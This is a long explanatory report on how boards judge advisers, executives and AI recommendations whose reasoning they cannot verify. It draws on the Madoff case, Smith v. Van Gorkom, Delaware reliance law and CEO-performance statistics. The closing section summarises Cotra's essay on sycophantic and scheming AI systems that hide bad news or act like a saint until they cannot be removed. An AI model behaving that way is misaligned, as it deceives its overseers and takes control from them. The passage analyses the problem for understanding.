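Markopolos sent a longer version of his case in 2005. In the emails titled *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting* (Lamore, Nee and colleagues, 2005), the examiner Peter Lamore wrote that Markopolos wanted to make money by exposing the alleged fraud and was on "a fishing expedition". An informant's interests are worth considering, but they had no bearing on whether the options existed. Skinner (2008) quotes a passage in which Markopolos had pointed out that no reward was due if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

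One of the warnings came from Renaissance. In 2004 SEC staff found emails in which the firm's employees discussed money it had placed with Madoff. They had worked out that the options exchange was too small for his trades, and that he could hardly have found anyone to take the other side privately. Renaissance reduced its investment. The full report from Kotz's office names the firm, though Kotz does not name it in his testimony.

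The failed examinations made things worse, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had looked at his business and found no fraud. The examiners had largely taken his word, so the investors did not have the independent check they thought they had.

### Confirming results without knowing the reasons

Medallion's outside investors could not understand its trades either, but others could confirm that the trades had happened. In the arrangements with Deutsche Bank and Barclays, the banks held the positions in their own accounts and kept their own records. In 2014, a US Senate subcommittee investigating the use of these arrangements to reduce tax reported that they had produced about $34 billion in profits, a finding that did not require knowing why the trading signals worked.

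Madoff's firm placed the supposed trades, held the supposed shares and printed the statements. Its auditor was a practice with one active accountant. When a London investment firm asked to send in a major accounting firm, Madoff's side replied that only his brother could audit the business, because the method was secret. The London firm invested more than $200 million anyway, according to Markopolos's account to the SEC.

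A manager can keep a method secret and still let outsiders check the results. An auditor can count the shares in an account and confirm a sample of trades with the other parties without learning why the manager made them. So a secret method can be acceptable if someone independent holds the assets, confirms the trades and calculates the returns. The person checking must get the records directly from those outside parties, because a manager who invents trades can also forge the records.

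Feeder funds could not demand trading records as the SEC could, but they could have checked Madoff's statements against the exchanges' published figures and refused to invest without an independent custodian. Thorp, a mathematician who ran hedge funds, made that comparison in 1991 when a client asked him to review its investments. About half of the option trades he checked had supposedly taken place on days when nobody traded those options. Fairfield's managers are still defending their conduct in court. Hirsch, an expert witness in the case, disputes another expert's opinion that they acted as though they believed in good faith that Madoff was trading.

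Bank records could prove what Medallion had earned by July 2007, but not that its signals would still work in August. A board considering a new strategy is in a harder position because the plan has no results to check yet. An auditor can confirm that the company has the cash the plan requires and that the adviser's earlier clients earned what the adviser claims.

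## Smith v. Van Gorkom and the law on relying on advice

An auditor can confirm an adviser's past actions, but directors voting on a merger have to judge a price that nobody has tested. *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), decided by the Delaware Supreme Court, is the best-known American ruling on how much checking directors owe their shareholders. Delaware law governs the boards of many of the largest American companies because they are incorporated there. The court found that experienced and apparently honest directors had been grossly negligent in selling their company, even though the buyer paid 48 per cent more than the market price.

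### The sale of Trans Union

Trans Union, a railway car leasing company, had plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use the tax credits it earned by investing. Jerome Van Gorkom, its chairman and chief executive, was approaching retirement at 65. After failing to persuade Congress to pay out unused credits in cash, he began to consider selling the company.

The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, had made rough calculations for a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows most of the price and repays the loans from the company's own cash flow. They suggested that $50 a share would be very easy to finance and $60 very difficult. Van Gorkom said he would take $55 for his own shares. He then asked the controller whether a buyer who paid $55 a share, or $690 million in all, and put in $200 million of their own money could repay the rest within five years. The controller found that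 the buyer could repay all but $50 million to $80 million in that time.

This calculation shows how much a buyer could afford to borrow, not what the company is worth. Both depend on cash flow, but a company may be worth much more than a buyer can repay in five years.

On 13 September 1980 Van Gorkom proposed the price to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed within days and demanded a decision by the evening of Sunday 21 September. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday 20 September without telling most of the directors why. An hour before the meeting he told his senior managers about the deal, and nearly all of them opposed it. Romans thought the price was too low.

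Van Gorkom spoke to the board for 20 minutes. He didn't mention that he had suggested the $55 himself, or how he had arrived at it. The merger agreement came too late for anyone to study, and the directors had neither a written summary of it nor a valuation of the company. Van Gorkom had not invited the company's investment bank, Salomon Brothers. Romans told the directors that he thought $55 was at the low end of the fair range, and that his studies were not valuations. After about two hours, they approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, before he or any other director had read it.

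The price did look generous next to the market:

| Compared with | Share price | Premium at $55 |
|---|---|---|
| Last closing price before the deal | $37.25 | 48% |
| Midpoint of the year's high and low | $33.88 | 62% |
| Highest price in the previous six years | $39.50 | 39% |

### Why the premium was not enough

A lower court ruled for the directors, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. Both courts applied the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that their decision was best for the company. Shareholders who sue have to rebut that presumption. Nobody accused these directors of fraud or self-dealing, so the main question was whether they had informed themselves of all the important information reasonably available. The Supreme Court held that directors lose the rule's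 protection if they were grossly negligent in informing themselves, which is much worse than an ordinary lapse.

The directors had judged the $55 offer by comparing it with a market price that Van Gorkom and other board members believed was too low. If the company was worth $65 a share, for example, shareholders would still get $10 a share too little, even with a 48 per cent premium over the market price. The market price is also the price of a single share, while Pritzker was buying control of the whole company.

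The judges noted that no director asked Romans why he put $55 at the bottom of his range, asked to see his study, or asked whether his department could assess the price in the 36 hours that remained. Asking these questions takes no skill in valuation. A director who had asked Van Gorkom where the $55 came from could have found out that he chose it to suit a loan.

The reasons for the recommendation were short, and the people who knew them were in the room, so it was not opaque in the sense used in this report. The ruling is clear about directors who don't ask for reasons, but it gives much less guidance for directors who ask and can't follow the answer.

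The directors also argued that the market had tested the price afterwards. But the original agreement barred Trans Union from seeking other bids. In October, when 15 key employees threatened to resign over the deal, Pritzker agreed to relax this restriction, and the board approved the changes before anyone had written them down. The written version let Trans Union seek other bids but made it harder to accept one, because a rival now had to complete a deal or sign a definitive agreement by 10 February.

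Two rivals appeared. The investment firm KKR offered $60 a share in December but withdrew within hours, after the manager who ran the railcar business left its buying group. Van Gorkom had just spoken to the manager but denied causing him to leave. Van Gorkom did not tell the board about the offer that afternoon because he considered it dead. GE Credit was prepared to offer $2 to $5 a share more than Pritzker, but it needed another 60 to 90 days, and Pritzker refused to extend the deadline.

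The court sent the case back for a judge to value the company, without finding that $55 a share was too low. The directors would owe damages only if the shares were worth more than $55.

### The case for trusting the directors

Justice McNeilly, who dissented, thought the majority had badly underrated the board. The five inside directors had worked at Trans Union for a combined 116 years. The five outside directors had a combined 78 years' experience as chief executives, and one of them, Graham Morgan, had taken part in 31 or 32 takeovers. The board had reviewed a five-year forecast in July and the results of an 18-month consulting study in August. In McNeilly's view, these men knew the company "like the back of their hands" and could make an informed decision on the spot. He also pointed out that Salomon Brothers had approached more than 150 companies without getting a firm offer that beat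 Pritzker's. He treated KKR's offer as withdrawn. Justice Christie also dissented, in a few lines.

McNeilly vouches for the directors, and his evidence is good but limited. Running a railcar company gives people little practice in pricing one, and this board had never considered a sale before. Morgan's experience with takeovers was more relevant, but even he couldn't use it to work out how Van Gorkom had chosen the price. McNeilly has a better point about the search. Approaching 150 companies is a serious effort, and nobody can be sure that GE Credit would have paid more if it had been given time.

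Van Gorkom never accepted the ruling. Directors & Boards' *Legacy Examined* reports that in 1987 he published his own account of the sale, in which he disputed the court's interpretation of the board's actions.

### What followed

The parties settled for $23.5 million before any judge had valued the company. That is about $1.85 for each of the 12.7 million shares involved, slightly less than the smallest increase GE Credit had considered. Because a settlement is a compromise, the amount doesn't show what the shares were worth.

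The law professor Stephen Bainbridge, quoted in Delaware Litigation's *Smith v. Van Gorkom Revisited* (2008), calls the ruling arguably the most important corporate law decision of the twentieth century. Mitchell (2023), in *Proceduralism*, describes it as the first of three Delaware decisions within 18 months that weakened the business judgment rule. Directors now had reason to fear losing their own money, and the state legislature responded in 1986 by letting companies add a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

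This greatly reduced the practical risk to directors. Mondaq's *Dow Chemical Decision* explains that plaintiffs in a later case against Dow's directors had to allege specific facts showing bad faith because the company had such a clause. Directors who behaved today as Trans Union's did would probably pay nothing if their company had a similar clause, though a court could still block a badly considered deal before it closed.

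Gross negligence still matters when a deal involves a conflict of interest. The current Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* protects some of these deals if independent directors approve them "in good faith and without gross negligence". The legislature added protections of this kind in 2025, and the state's Supreme Court upheld them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Delaware “Safe Harbor” Amendments Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court* (2026).

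### When directors may rely on an expert

Section 141(e) of the same law gives directors a separate defence when they rely on someone else's work. In 1980 it covered company officers, independent accountants, and appraisers the board had carefully chosen. It now covers outside experts of any kind.

A director must rely on the advice in good faith. If the advice comes from the company's own officers or employees, the wording requires little else. If it comes from an outsider, the director must also reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's "professional or expert competence", and someone must have selected the outsider with reasonable care on the company's behalf. A board meets the first of these extra conditions if it asks a tax lawyer about tax, but probably not if it asks the same lawyer what a railcar company is worth. It will struggle to meet the second if it hires the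 chief executive's brother-in-law without considering anyone else.

Trans Union's directors tried this defence and lost. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that they could rely on their chairman's opinion of the price if it had a sound basis. But it said that a report must be relevant to the decision, and that directors must give it "good faith, not blind, reliance". The reports to Trans Union's board did not meet this test, because Van Gorkom was describing an agreement he hadn't read and Romans had not valued the company. In a 2000 case about severance pay at Disney, the same court added that expert advice does not excuse a board for missing something obvious.

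The protection also may not cover directors who have a personal interest in a deal. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* criticises Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles most of these disputes, for denying them the defence.

### Good process or a pile of paper?

Courts that apply the business judgment rule look at how directors reached a decision and seldom at whether it was right, as RAM LLP's *Delaware’s Business Judgment Rule* explains. The main reason is that judges are laypeople in business matters. They also see a decision only after it has gone wrong, when the danger looks obvious. Courts look harder at some takeovers and conflicts of interest.

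Judging directors by results would also discourage good risks. Suppose that a new product costs $10 million to develop and has a 30 per cent chance of earning $50 million. The company gains

0.3 × 50 − 10 = $5 million

on average, but it loses money seven times out of ten. Directors who had to pay for failures would turn the project down, although shareholders with money in many companies would want them to accept it.

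When courts judge directors by their procedure, directors can buy the appearance of a careful one. The usual example is the fairness opinion, a letter in which an investment bank states that the price in a deal is fair to shareholders from a financial point of view. The court in Van Gorkom said that the law doesn't require a fairness opinion, and that a company's own managers may be better placed to value the company. But a board that fears a lawsuit has a reason to get the letter anyway.

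A fairness opinion can be useful because somebody has to value the company to write it, which nobody did for Trans Union. Directors can also question its assumptions about sales or costs, even if they can't follow the whole calculation. The conclusion that the price is fair is much less informative. Romans's range of $55 to $65 a share spans about $125 million for the whole company, and a bank could call any price within it fair.

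The bank's fee may also depend on the deal going through. Salomon Brothers' terms are an example, although it was not giving a fairness opinion. It would receive $500,000 for expenses, plus three-eighths of one per cent of the total price if it found a better buyer. By McNeilly's figures, a sale at $56 a share would have earned it about $2.65 million. Raising the price to $60 would have brought shareholders another $50 million but the bank only about $190,000. A bank on these terms would gain roughly 14 times as much from getting a deal at $56 as from raising the price by $4.

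The bank RBC had a conflict of interest when it advised the ambulance company Rural/Metro on its sale, because it was also trying to finance the buyer. In 2014 the Court of Chancery held RBC liable for its part in the board's failures. Skadden (2014) warned that the decision left directors who conscientiously rely on a banker less than "fully protected".

It is hard to say whether all this paperwork improves decisions, but lawyers treat it as a defence. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* describes the board's records as both the plaintiff's main weapon and the company's main shield, which gives directors a reason to write minutes for a future judge. Still, the questions that the court listed in Van Gorkom were easy to ask and would have exposed a serious weakness in the proposal. A procedure is worth having if it makes someone ask questions like these while the board can still reject the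 proposal. But a judge reading the minutes years later may not be able to tell a genuine question from one that a lawyer drafted for the record.

### When the adviser is software

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee the risks of AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The legislature has not addressed the question either. *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2026) lists changes to three sections, but none to 141(e). Applying the rules to an AI recommendation therefore means reasoning from older cases about people.

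Software almost certainly doesn't count as an expert under the present wording of Section 141(e), which protects reliance on officers, employees, committees and "any other person". An investment bank is legally a person, but a program is not. An article on Mondaq concludes that directors must rely on the people who use and check the AI, not on its output. California's statute also lists the kinds of people directors may rely on, and an article on JD Supra raises the same doubt about whether software counts.

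In practice, though, an officer will usually present the machine's recommendation, and the law's wording is less strict about relying on officers than on outside experts. A finance director could put an AI system's strategy on a slide and call it a management report. Smith v. Van Gorkom suggests that this wouldn't always protect the board. The directors in that case lost their protection because Van Gorkom presented an agreement he hadn't read, and an officer who presents a strategy they can neither explain nor test is doing much the same thing. No court seems to have ruled on this, but the argument looks strong.

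Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, thinks there is a more basic problem than the word "person". Her example is a board deciding whether to sell the company's shares to the public for the first time. A traditional analyst would predict the share price from the company's return on equity, using figures from similar companies. An AI might find that the chief executive's looks or the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange improve the prediction. Some of these patterns will be coincidences, and others will stop working when conditions change. If the system is a black box, the directors won't know which patterns it used.

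Langenbucher argues that company law assumes directors can talk to their advisers. German courts make this explicit. In one case, a company's directors raised capital in a way that a lawyer on its supervisory board had proposed and that courts later found illegal. The directors argued that they had relied on him and his firm in good faith. The court rejected this defence because directors must use their own knowledge and experience to check whether an expert's advice is plausible. A director can ask a human expert whether a concern about the data would change the conclusion, and why. Langenbucher doubts that anyone can have this conversation with an AI, so she treats it as neither an ordinary tool nor an expert.

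Some of Langenbucher's essay has dated. It is mostly about systems that search data for predictors, and a director can now question a language model at length and get fluent replies. But the experiments described earlier suggest that people may find such replies convincing even when they have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The replies are therefore weaker evidence than those of Langenbucher's human expert.

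She would let boards use such systems, and thinks courts should decide how closely to look based on the kind of decision and how much of it the board has handed over. If an AI suggests a promising new antibiotic, the board can treat the chance of error as one more business risk and fund the research. If an AI picks a new director and the board appoints that person despite feeling uneasy, it is much less clear that the board made the decision.

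An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) sets a more practical standard for AI that a board uses to monitor the company. Directors needn't understand the system's internal mechanics, but they must make a good-faith effort to see that somebody validates and supervises it. If courts applied a similar standard to strategic advice, the elements of section 141(e) might translate like this:

| Element | For a banker | For an AI system |
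|---|---|---|
| A person to rely on | The bank | An officer or outside firm that has tested the system and will answer for the result |
| Competence | Experience with similar deals | Results on similar decisions, made after the system's training data ends |
| Careful selection | Rival candidates, fees and conflicts | Rival systems, the seller's interests, and proof that the tested version is the one in use |
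| Good faith | Asking where the price came from | Asking what information the system had, what it lacked, and whether small changes reverse its advice |

The competence row is the hardest to fill in because a company has few past mergers on which to test a system. Directors could still learn a lot from the last row, and they could ask the system the same question twice, as in the earlier test of human experts.

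American law is more forgiving of directors' own unexplained judgement. As Langenbucher notes, the business judgment rule leaves room for experience and intuition, so a board that rejects an AI's advice on a hunch probably keeps the rule's protection. A board that accepts advice it cannot explain is in a less certain position, even if the system has the better record. This makes some sense, because shareholders elect directors and can remove them, but it could push boards to favour their own judgement over that of a more reliable system.

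The business judgment rule will probably still protect most strategic decisions about AI, according to Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom*. The greater legal danger is neglect. Directors who never set up a system for monitoring a serious risk, or who knowingly ignore the one they have, can be liable even if their company's charter excuses carelessness, according to Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* Bongiorno and colleagues point out that black-box systems make this monitoring harder.

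Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that the Act unsettles courts' reasons for deferring to directors.

A law-firm memo reported in the D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) advises caution about appointing an AI specialist to the board, because the other directors may defer to the specialist and stop trying to learn about AI themselves. The board would then have to take one more adviser's judgement on trust. A specialist is also likely to come from the technology industry and may have investments in it or ties to the companies that sell AI systems.

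## Judging a chief executive by results

Directors judge chief executives by results all the time, although courts avoid judging directors that way. This seems sensible when directors can't evaluate a chief executive's strategy, because anyone can read the profits and the share price without knowing why the strategy was supposed to work. But luck also affects these results, and few chief executives stay long enough for it to average out.

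### A hundred years of evidence

Suppose a better chief executive adds 5 percentage points a year to a company's return, compared with an average one. That is a large difference, since it makes the company worth about 28 per cent more after five years. Everything else that affects the return, such as exchange rates or a rival's bankruptcy, makes it vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, so it falls within 25 points of its average in about two years out of three.

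The standard error, which is the typical error in an average, shrinks only with the square root of the number of years. After five years it is

25 ÷ √5 ≈ 11 points,

more than twice the difference the board is trying to detect. Researchers often want an effect to be at least two standard errors from zero before they believe it. Here the standard error would have to fall to 2.5 points, which takes

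(25 ÷ 2.5)² = 100 years.

| Years in the job | Standard error | Chance that the better executive's average return beats the average executive's expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 points | 58% |
| 5 | 11.2 points | 67% |
| 10 | 7.9 points | 74% |
| 25 | 5 points | 84% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 98% |

After five years, the better executive still has a one in three chance of looking worse than average. Good results are just as hard to interpret. Suppose half of all candidates are better executives and half are average. If a company beats expectations by 10 points a year for five years, the chance that it has one of the better executives rises only from 50 to 57 per cent, because an average one would get such results nearly as often.

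Checking the share price every day doesn't help, because each daily figure contains a smaller part of the 5 points and proportionately more noise. Medallion could measure its small edge because it made a huge number of separate bets, while a chief executive may make only a few large ones.

Kahneman makes a similar point in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in a passage reproduced by Wright, in *Kahneman*. He thinks 0.30 would be a very generous estimate of the correlation between a firm's success and the quality of its chief executive. Imagine many pairs of similar firms in which one has the better leader. If both quality and success follow bell curves, the better leader will have the more successful firm in

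½ + arcsin(0.30) ÷ π ≈ 60 per cent of pairs,

where the angle is in radians. Tossing a coin would get 50 per cent. Kahneman adds that odds of 3 to 2 are a very significant advantage, in business as at the racetrack. So choosing a good leader can be well worth the trouble, even though the firm's results afterwards say little about whether the board succeeded.

### How much difference does a chief executive make?

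Researchers have tried to replace guesses like Kahneman's with measurements. They take the profits of many companies over many years and estimate how much of the variation is associated with the year, the industry, the company and finally the chief executive. If a company's profits are unusually high throughout one chief executive's tenure, they attribute the difference to that person. Most estimates of the chief executive's share are near 15 per cent, according to *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2016).

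In 2014 the management professor Markus Fitza challenged these estimates with data on the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012, as Carrier Management (2015) reports. The standard method attributed 17.7 per cent of the variation in profits to chief executives. When Fitza replaced the profits with random numbers, which the executives could not have affected, the method still attributed an average of 13.3 per cent of the variation to them. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5 per cent could clearly be distinguished from chance.

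The random result is less mysterious than it looks. Someone who serves for five years gets five random numbers, and their average will almost never equal the company's long-run average. The method treats the gap as that person's achievement. With purely random data, the total it credits to executives in this way should be about the number of executives beyond one per company, divided by the number of yearly results. Quigley and Graffin's own sample had 3,627 executives at 1,399 companies and 20,348 yearly results, so the formula gives

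(3,627 − 1,399) ÷ 20,348 ≈ 11 per cent,

which is what they found when they repeated Fitza's test.

| Study and method | Chief executives' share, real profits | Chief executives' share, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, standard method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, standard method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

A multilevel model estimates how widely executives differ as a group, so a few lucky years are much less likely to distort its results. Quigley and Graffin are right that Fitza subtracted too much. All the variation in his random data is noise, but a good part of the variation in real data comes from industries and companies, so there is less noise that the method could count as skill. When Quigley and Graffin applied the usual correction to the standard method, the executives' share fell from 18 to 13 per cent, not to 4.

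But neither correction removes luck that lasts for a whole tenure. A new chief executive may launch a product that a predecessor developed, or inherit a scandal, as Mary Barra did at General Motors with the recall of faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin accept this, but expect such luck to cancel out over many executives, because it hides real differences as often as it creates false ones.

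This part of their argument is wrong. Suppose half of all executives add 2 points to profits and the other half subtract 2, and that lasting luck independently adds or subtracts another 2. A quarter of executives then show a result of +4, half show 0 and a quarter show −4. Luck has hidden the skill of the half who show 0, as their argument implies. But these studies measure the average squared distance from the mean, which luck has doubled from 4 to 8. Half of the apparent effect of executives would be luck, and a larger sample wouldn't change that.

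Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that better methods do not support the larger estimates of the CEO effect, and that the effect is mostly due to chance. Quigley et al. (2021) describe growing evidence that the effect is meaningfully large and differs between countries. Quigley was one of Fitza's original critics, so this isn't an independent assessment.

How much credit executives get also depends on the order in which researchers consider the possible influences on profits. In Quigley and Graffin's data, the executives' share rises from 18 to 52.8 per cent if they are considered before the year, the industry and the company. A company that is always profitable may have a good business or a series of good leaders, and researchers can't tell which from profits alone. The executives' effect fell substantially when Quigley and Graffin matched them with profits from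 two or three years later, although a long-term strategy might take at least that long to raise profits.

For a board, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Among pairs of companies alike in everything these studies control for, the better executive would lead the company that was more profitable in a given year in about 58 per cent of pairs on Fitza's lowest estimate, and in about 68 per cent on Quigley and Graffin's highest.

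### Paying and dismissing people for luck

A board that doesn't understand a strategy can still discount some of the luck in the results by comparing the company with others in its industry. If every oil company's profits double when the price of oil rises, no chief executive deserves the credit. But Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2001 that boards paid for this kind of luck. They looked at changes in profits caused by things executives could not control, including the oil price and exchange rates. A dollar of profit from these causes raised pay about as much as any other dollar. Companies with a large shareholder on the board paid less for luck.

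Paying an executive more in good times can make sense. When an industry booms, rivals may offer the executive more money, and the board has to match them or find someone new. That would explain a rise in pay, but not why companies with a large shareholder watching would need to raise it less.

Chief executives can lose their jobs through bad luck. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan studied 1,590 departures of chief executives between 1993 and 2001. They split each company's performance into the part that came from its industry and the rest. When the industry part fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile, the chance of a forced departure rose by about 50 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of dismissal in a year, for example, would rise to about 4.5 per cent.

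This may be a mistake, but a downturn could also reveal which executives were careful. A careless executive and a careful one may get similar results while demand is growing, but only the careful one may have kept enough cash to survive a recession. Directors who learn this in a recession have a reason to act then. That reason applies only to executives who did worse than their peers, so it doesn't justify dismissing someone for the industry's losses alone.

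### How boards learn from a record

Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so researchers usually use press reports, the timing of the announcement and the person's age to guess whether a departure was forced. By these methods, most studies classify only 13 to 21 per cent of departures as forced. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) instead estimates how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well, whoever made the decision.

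Their sample covered 2,977 American companies and 2,727 departures from 1993 to 2011. They measured performance by share returns relative to the industry. Their simpler method assumes that in the best-performing tenth of companies, nobody leaves because of poor results. About 7.7 per cent of chief executives there left each year, against 18.7 per cent in the worst tenth. Some of those in the worst tenth would have left anyway, so the chance that poor results made an executive leave was

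(18.7 − 7.7) ÷ (100 − 7.7) ≈ 12 per cent.

Averaged over all companies, 4.4 per cent of chief executives a year left for performance-related reasons, which was 38 per cent of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even at the best companies, put the share at 55 per cent. Departures described as voluntary were about twice as common at the worst companies as at the best, which suggests that many were not fully voluntary. Some executives may have resigned before the board asked them to, so these figures don't cover dismissals alone.

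Jenter and Lewellen then tested how boards use the record. If an executive's ability never changes, a result from ten years ago is as informative as one from last year, and a sensible board should give them equal weight. After ten years, one more bad year should hardly change the board's opinion.

When boards decided whether to dismiss a chief executive, results from three years earlier had about a third of the influence of results from one year earlier, and older results had almost none. A bad year raised the risk of dismissal about as much in an executive's tenth year as in the second. Either boards fail to work out how good their chief executive is, even after a decade, or an executive's suitability changes so fast that old results are out of date. The second explanation is plausible, since someone who was good at opening shops may be bad at closing them. But it makes the statistical problem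 worse, because if only the last four years count, the standard error in the earlier example never falls below 12.5 points.

A board doesn't need to be certain, though. It has to choose between its present chief executive and a likely replacement, and it can't put off the choice for a century. Suppose that executives' abilities follow a bell curve, typically differing from the average by 5 points a year, with the same noise as before. After five years, the best estimate of someone's ability is only

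5² ÷ (5² + 25² ÷ 5) = 1/6

of the gap between their results and the average. An executive who has trailed by 12 points a year is therefore probably about 2 points below average. At a company worth $10 billion, that is $200 million a year. The evidence is weak, but the board should still act on it if replacing the executive costs less than the likely gain.

In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), Lucian Taylor used a more elaborate model of this choice to estimate how expensive a dismissal would have to seem to explain why boards fire so few chief executives. He found that the average board acts as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Most of that figure reflected the executive's hold on the job, including directors' reluctance to dismiss a colleague, rather than a real cost to shareholders. In the model, removing that hold would raise shareholder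 value by 3 per cent.

Jenter and Lewellen's results weaken this conclusion. Taylor was trying to explain a low rate of forced departures, but if many departures counted as voluntary were really dismissals, boards are less reluctant to fire executives than they appear. Boards also act on more than returns. After corporate misconduct or a campaign by activist shareholders, a smaller fall in performance was enough to end an executive's tenure.

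### When the strategy itself is hard to judge

Directors could try to judge the strategy before its results arrive, with help from securities analysts, who study companies, forecast their earnings and tell investors whether to buy the shares. If analysts could recognise a good strategy, the board could use the share price as a second opinion. But analysts have limited time, and some strategies take much longer to understand than others.

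*Corporate Strategy, Analyst Coverage, and the Uniqueness Paradox* (Litov, Moreton and Zenger, 2012) measured how unusual each company's combination of businesses was. The study covered about 7,600 listed companies over 23 years, as *The Lemons Problem in Markets for Strategy* (Benner and Zenger, 2016) describes it. Fewer analysts followed the companies with unusual combinations, and those who did could follow fewer other companies, which suggests that analysing them took longer. Their shares traded at a discount associated with this lack of coverage, but unusual strategies were generally more valuable even after the discount.

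Todd Zenger, who worked on both papers, had long believed that the market assessed strategies well. In *Strategy* (Zenger, 2013), he recalls that he used to dismiss chief executives' complaints about investors as sour grapes. In 1999 a former student at Monsanto sent him an analyst's report on the company, which then combined drugs, agricultural chemicals and agricultural biotechnology. Different analysts normally covered each industry, and the report described how hard it was even to coordinate their schedules. It concluded that Monsanto would probably "have to change its structure to be more properly analyzed and valued". The analyst may have had other reasons to dislike the combination, but this one concerned analysts' convenience, not whether the businesses belonged together.

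A board can't always solve the problem by counting how many analysts agree. *Corporate strategy uniqueness, analyst herding, and financing constraints* (2020) found that analysts were more likely to follow one another's forecasts when a company's strategy was unusual. As with Goldman's disciples, their agreement then adds little evidence.

Benner and Zenger explain the discount with an idea from the economist George Akerlof. In 1970 he described a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"). Buyers will pay only what a car of average quality is worth, so owners of good cars keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer even less, and in the extreme case only lemons remain on sale.

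Suppose that half of all unusual strategies would make a company worth $120 million, and the other half would make it worth $60 million. Investors can't tell which is which, so they value any company with an unusual strategy at $90 million. Everyone understands the ordinary strategy, so investors correctly value a company that follows it at $100 million. An honest chief executive with a $120 million strategy can therefore raise today's share price by giving it up for the ordinary one. Unlike the owner of a good used car, who can only refuse to sell, the executive can switch to a strategy that investors find easier to judge.

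Benner and Zenger argue that some standard remedies for bad management add to the pressure to choose an ordinary strategy. Share options do so by rewarding executives for raising the current share price. Independent directors are well placed to stop an executive from misusing the company's money, but they may understand an unusual plan less well than insiders do, and may push for one that investors will like. Large shareholders who intend to stay for years are more promising, because they can study the strategy and wait. A private owner can go further. When Koch Industries bought the paper and building-products company Georgia-Pacific in 2005, the Financial Times noted that Georgia-Pacific's awkward mix of businesses had been trading for less than the sum of its parts.

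Most of these claims are predictions, and the argument about independent directors has little direct evidence behind it. The numerical example also shows why pressure from investors isn't necessarily harmful. If every company with an unusual strategy switches to the ordinary one, the good half lose $20 million each, but the bad half gain $40 million each, so the average rises from $90 million to $100 million. If only the bad half switched, the average would rise to $110 million, but this would require knowing which companies were in that half.

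However, Hoberg and Phillips (2014) found in *Product Market Uniqueness, Organizational Form and Stock Market Valuations* that investors valued companies with more unusual products more highly than their peers. Both findings can be true, because a new kind of product may be easy for investors to see and admire, while an odd combination of ordinary businesses takes several analysts to understand. *The technological uniqueness paradox* (2026) describes a trade-off in companies' patents. Rivals find unusual technology harder to copy, but its owner can learn less from their inventions.

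A low share price is poor evidence of whether a strategy is good, because an executive can say that the market doesn't understand the strategy whether it is brilliant or terrible. The directors can at least ask what an analyst would need to know to value the plan properly, and whether the company could publish that information without helping its rivals.

### An eight-year-old with a trillion dollars

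In a 2021 essay for Holden Karnofsky's blog, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described a much harder version of the board's problem. In her scenario, you are eight years old, your parents have left you a company worth $1 trillion, and you have no adult you can trust. You have to hire someone to run the company, manage your fortune and look after you as a parent would. You can interview the applicants or give them a work trial, but you can't see their CVs or ask for references.

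Cotra divides the applicants into three types. Saints want to help you and care about your long-term interests. Sycophants want your approval and will do whatever earns it. Schemers want control of the company for their own purposes. She uses the story to explain a danger in training AI systems. If trainers reward a system for work that looks good to them, a system with any of these motives might earn the reward.

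Suppose you ask each applicant to add up a lemonade stand's takings, then write a plan for the company, then decide whether you should go to the dentist.

| Applicant | Lemonade stand | Company plan | Dentist | Once in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | Correct | The best plan, even if it sounds dull | You should go | Looks after your interests |
| Sycophant | Correct | The plan you will like most | You needn't go | Keeps you pleased and hides bad news |
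| Schemer | Correct | Whatever is most likely to get the job | Whatever you seem to want to hear | Takes what they want |

The lemonade stand is the only task you can grade, and every applicant passes it. The Saint may do worst on the other two. If you have heard that honest adults make children go to the dentist, you might choose the applicant who insists on it, but a Schemer could have heard this too and insist on it to win the job. A longer trial would catch careless Schemers, but a patient Schemer would behave exactly like a Saint until you could no longer take the job back, much as Aphyer planned to do in the chess game.

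One reader of the essay pointed out that good intentions aren't enough, because a Saint who is slightly wrong about your interests could also do great harm. Another was more hopeful, suggesting that the people who train an AI system can watch it develop, a bit like knowing the applicants since childhood, and might notice a bad character before the system learns to hide it.

Companies already do something like this when they promote from within. Directors may have watched a candidate for 15 years, in jobs where mistakes were smaller and results came sooner. For outside candidates, they can check the CV and call former colleagues, including ones the candidate didn't suggest. Directors are also adults with business experience, so they can judge more of the test answers than the child can. Auditors can tell them whether the money exists, and a court can punish an executive who steals it.

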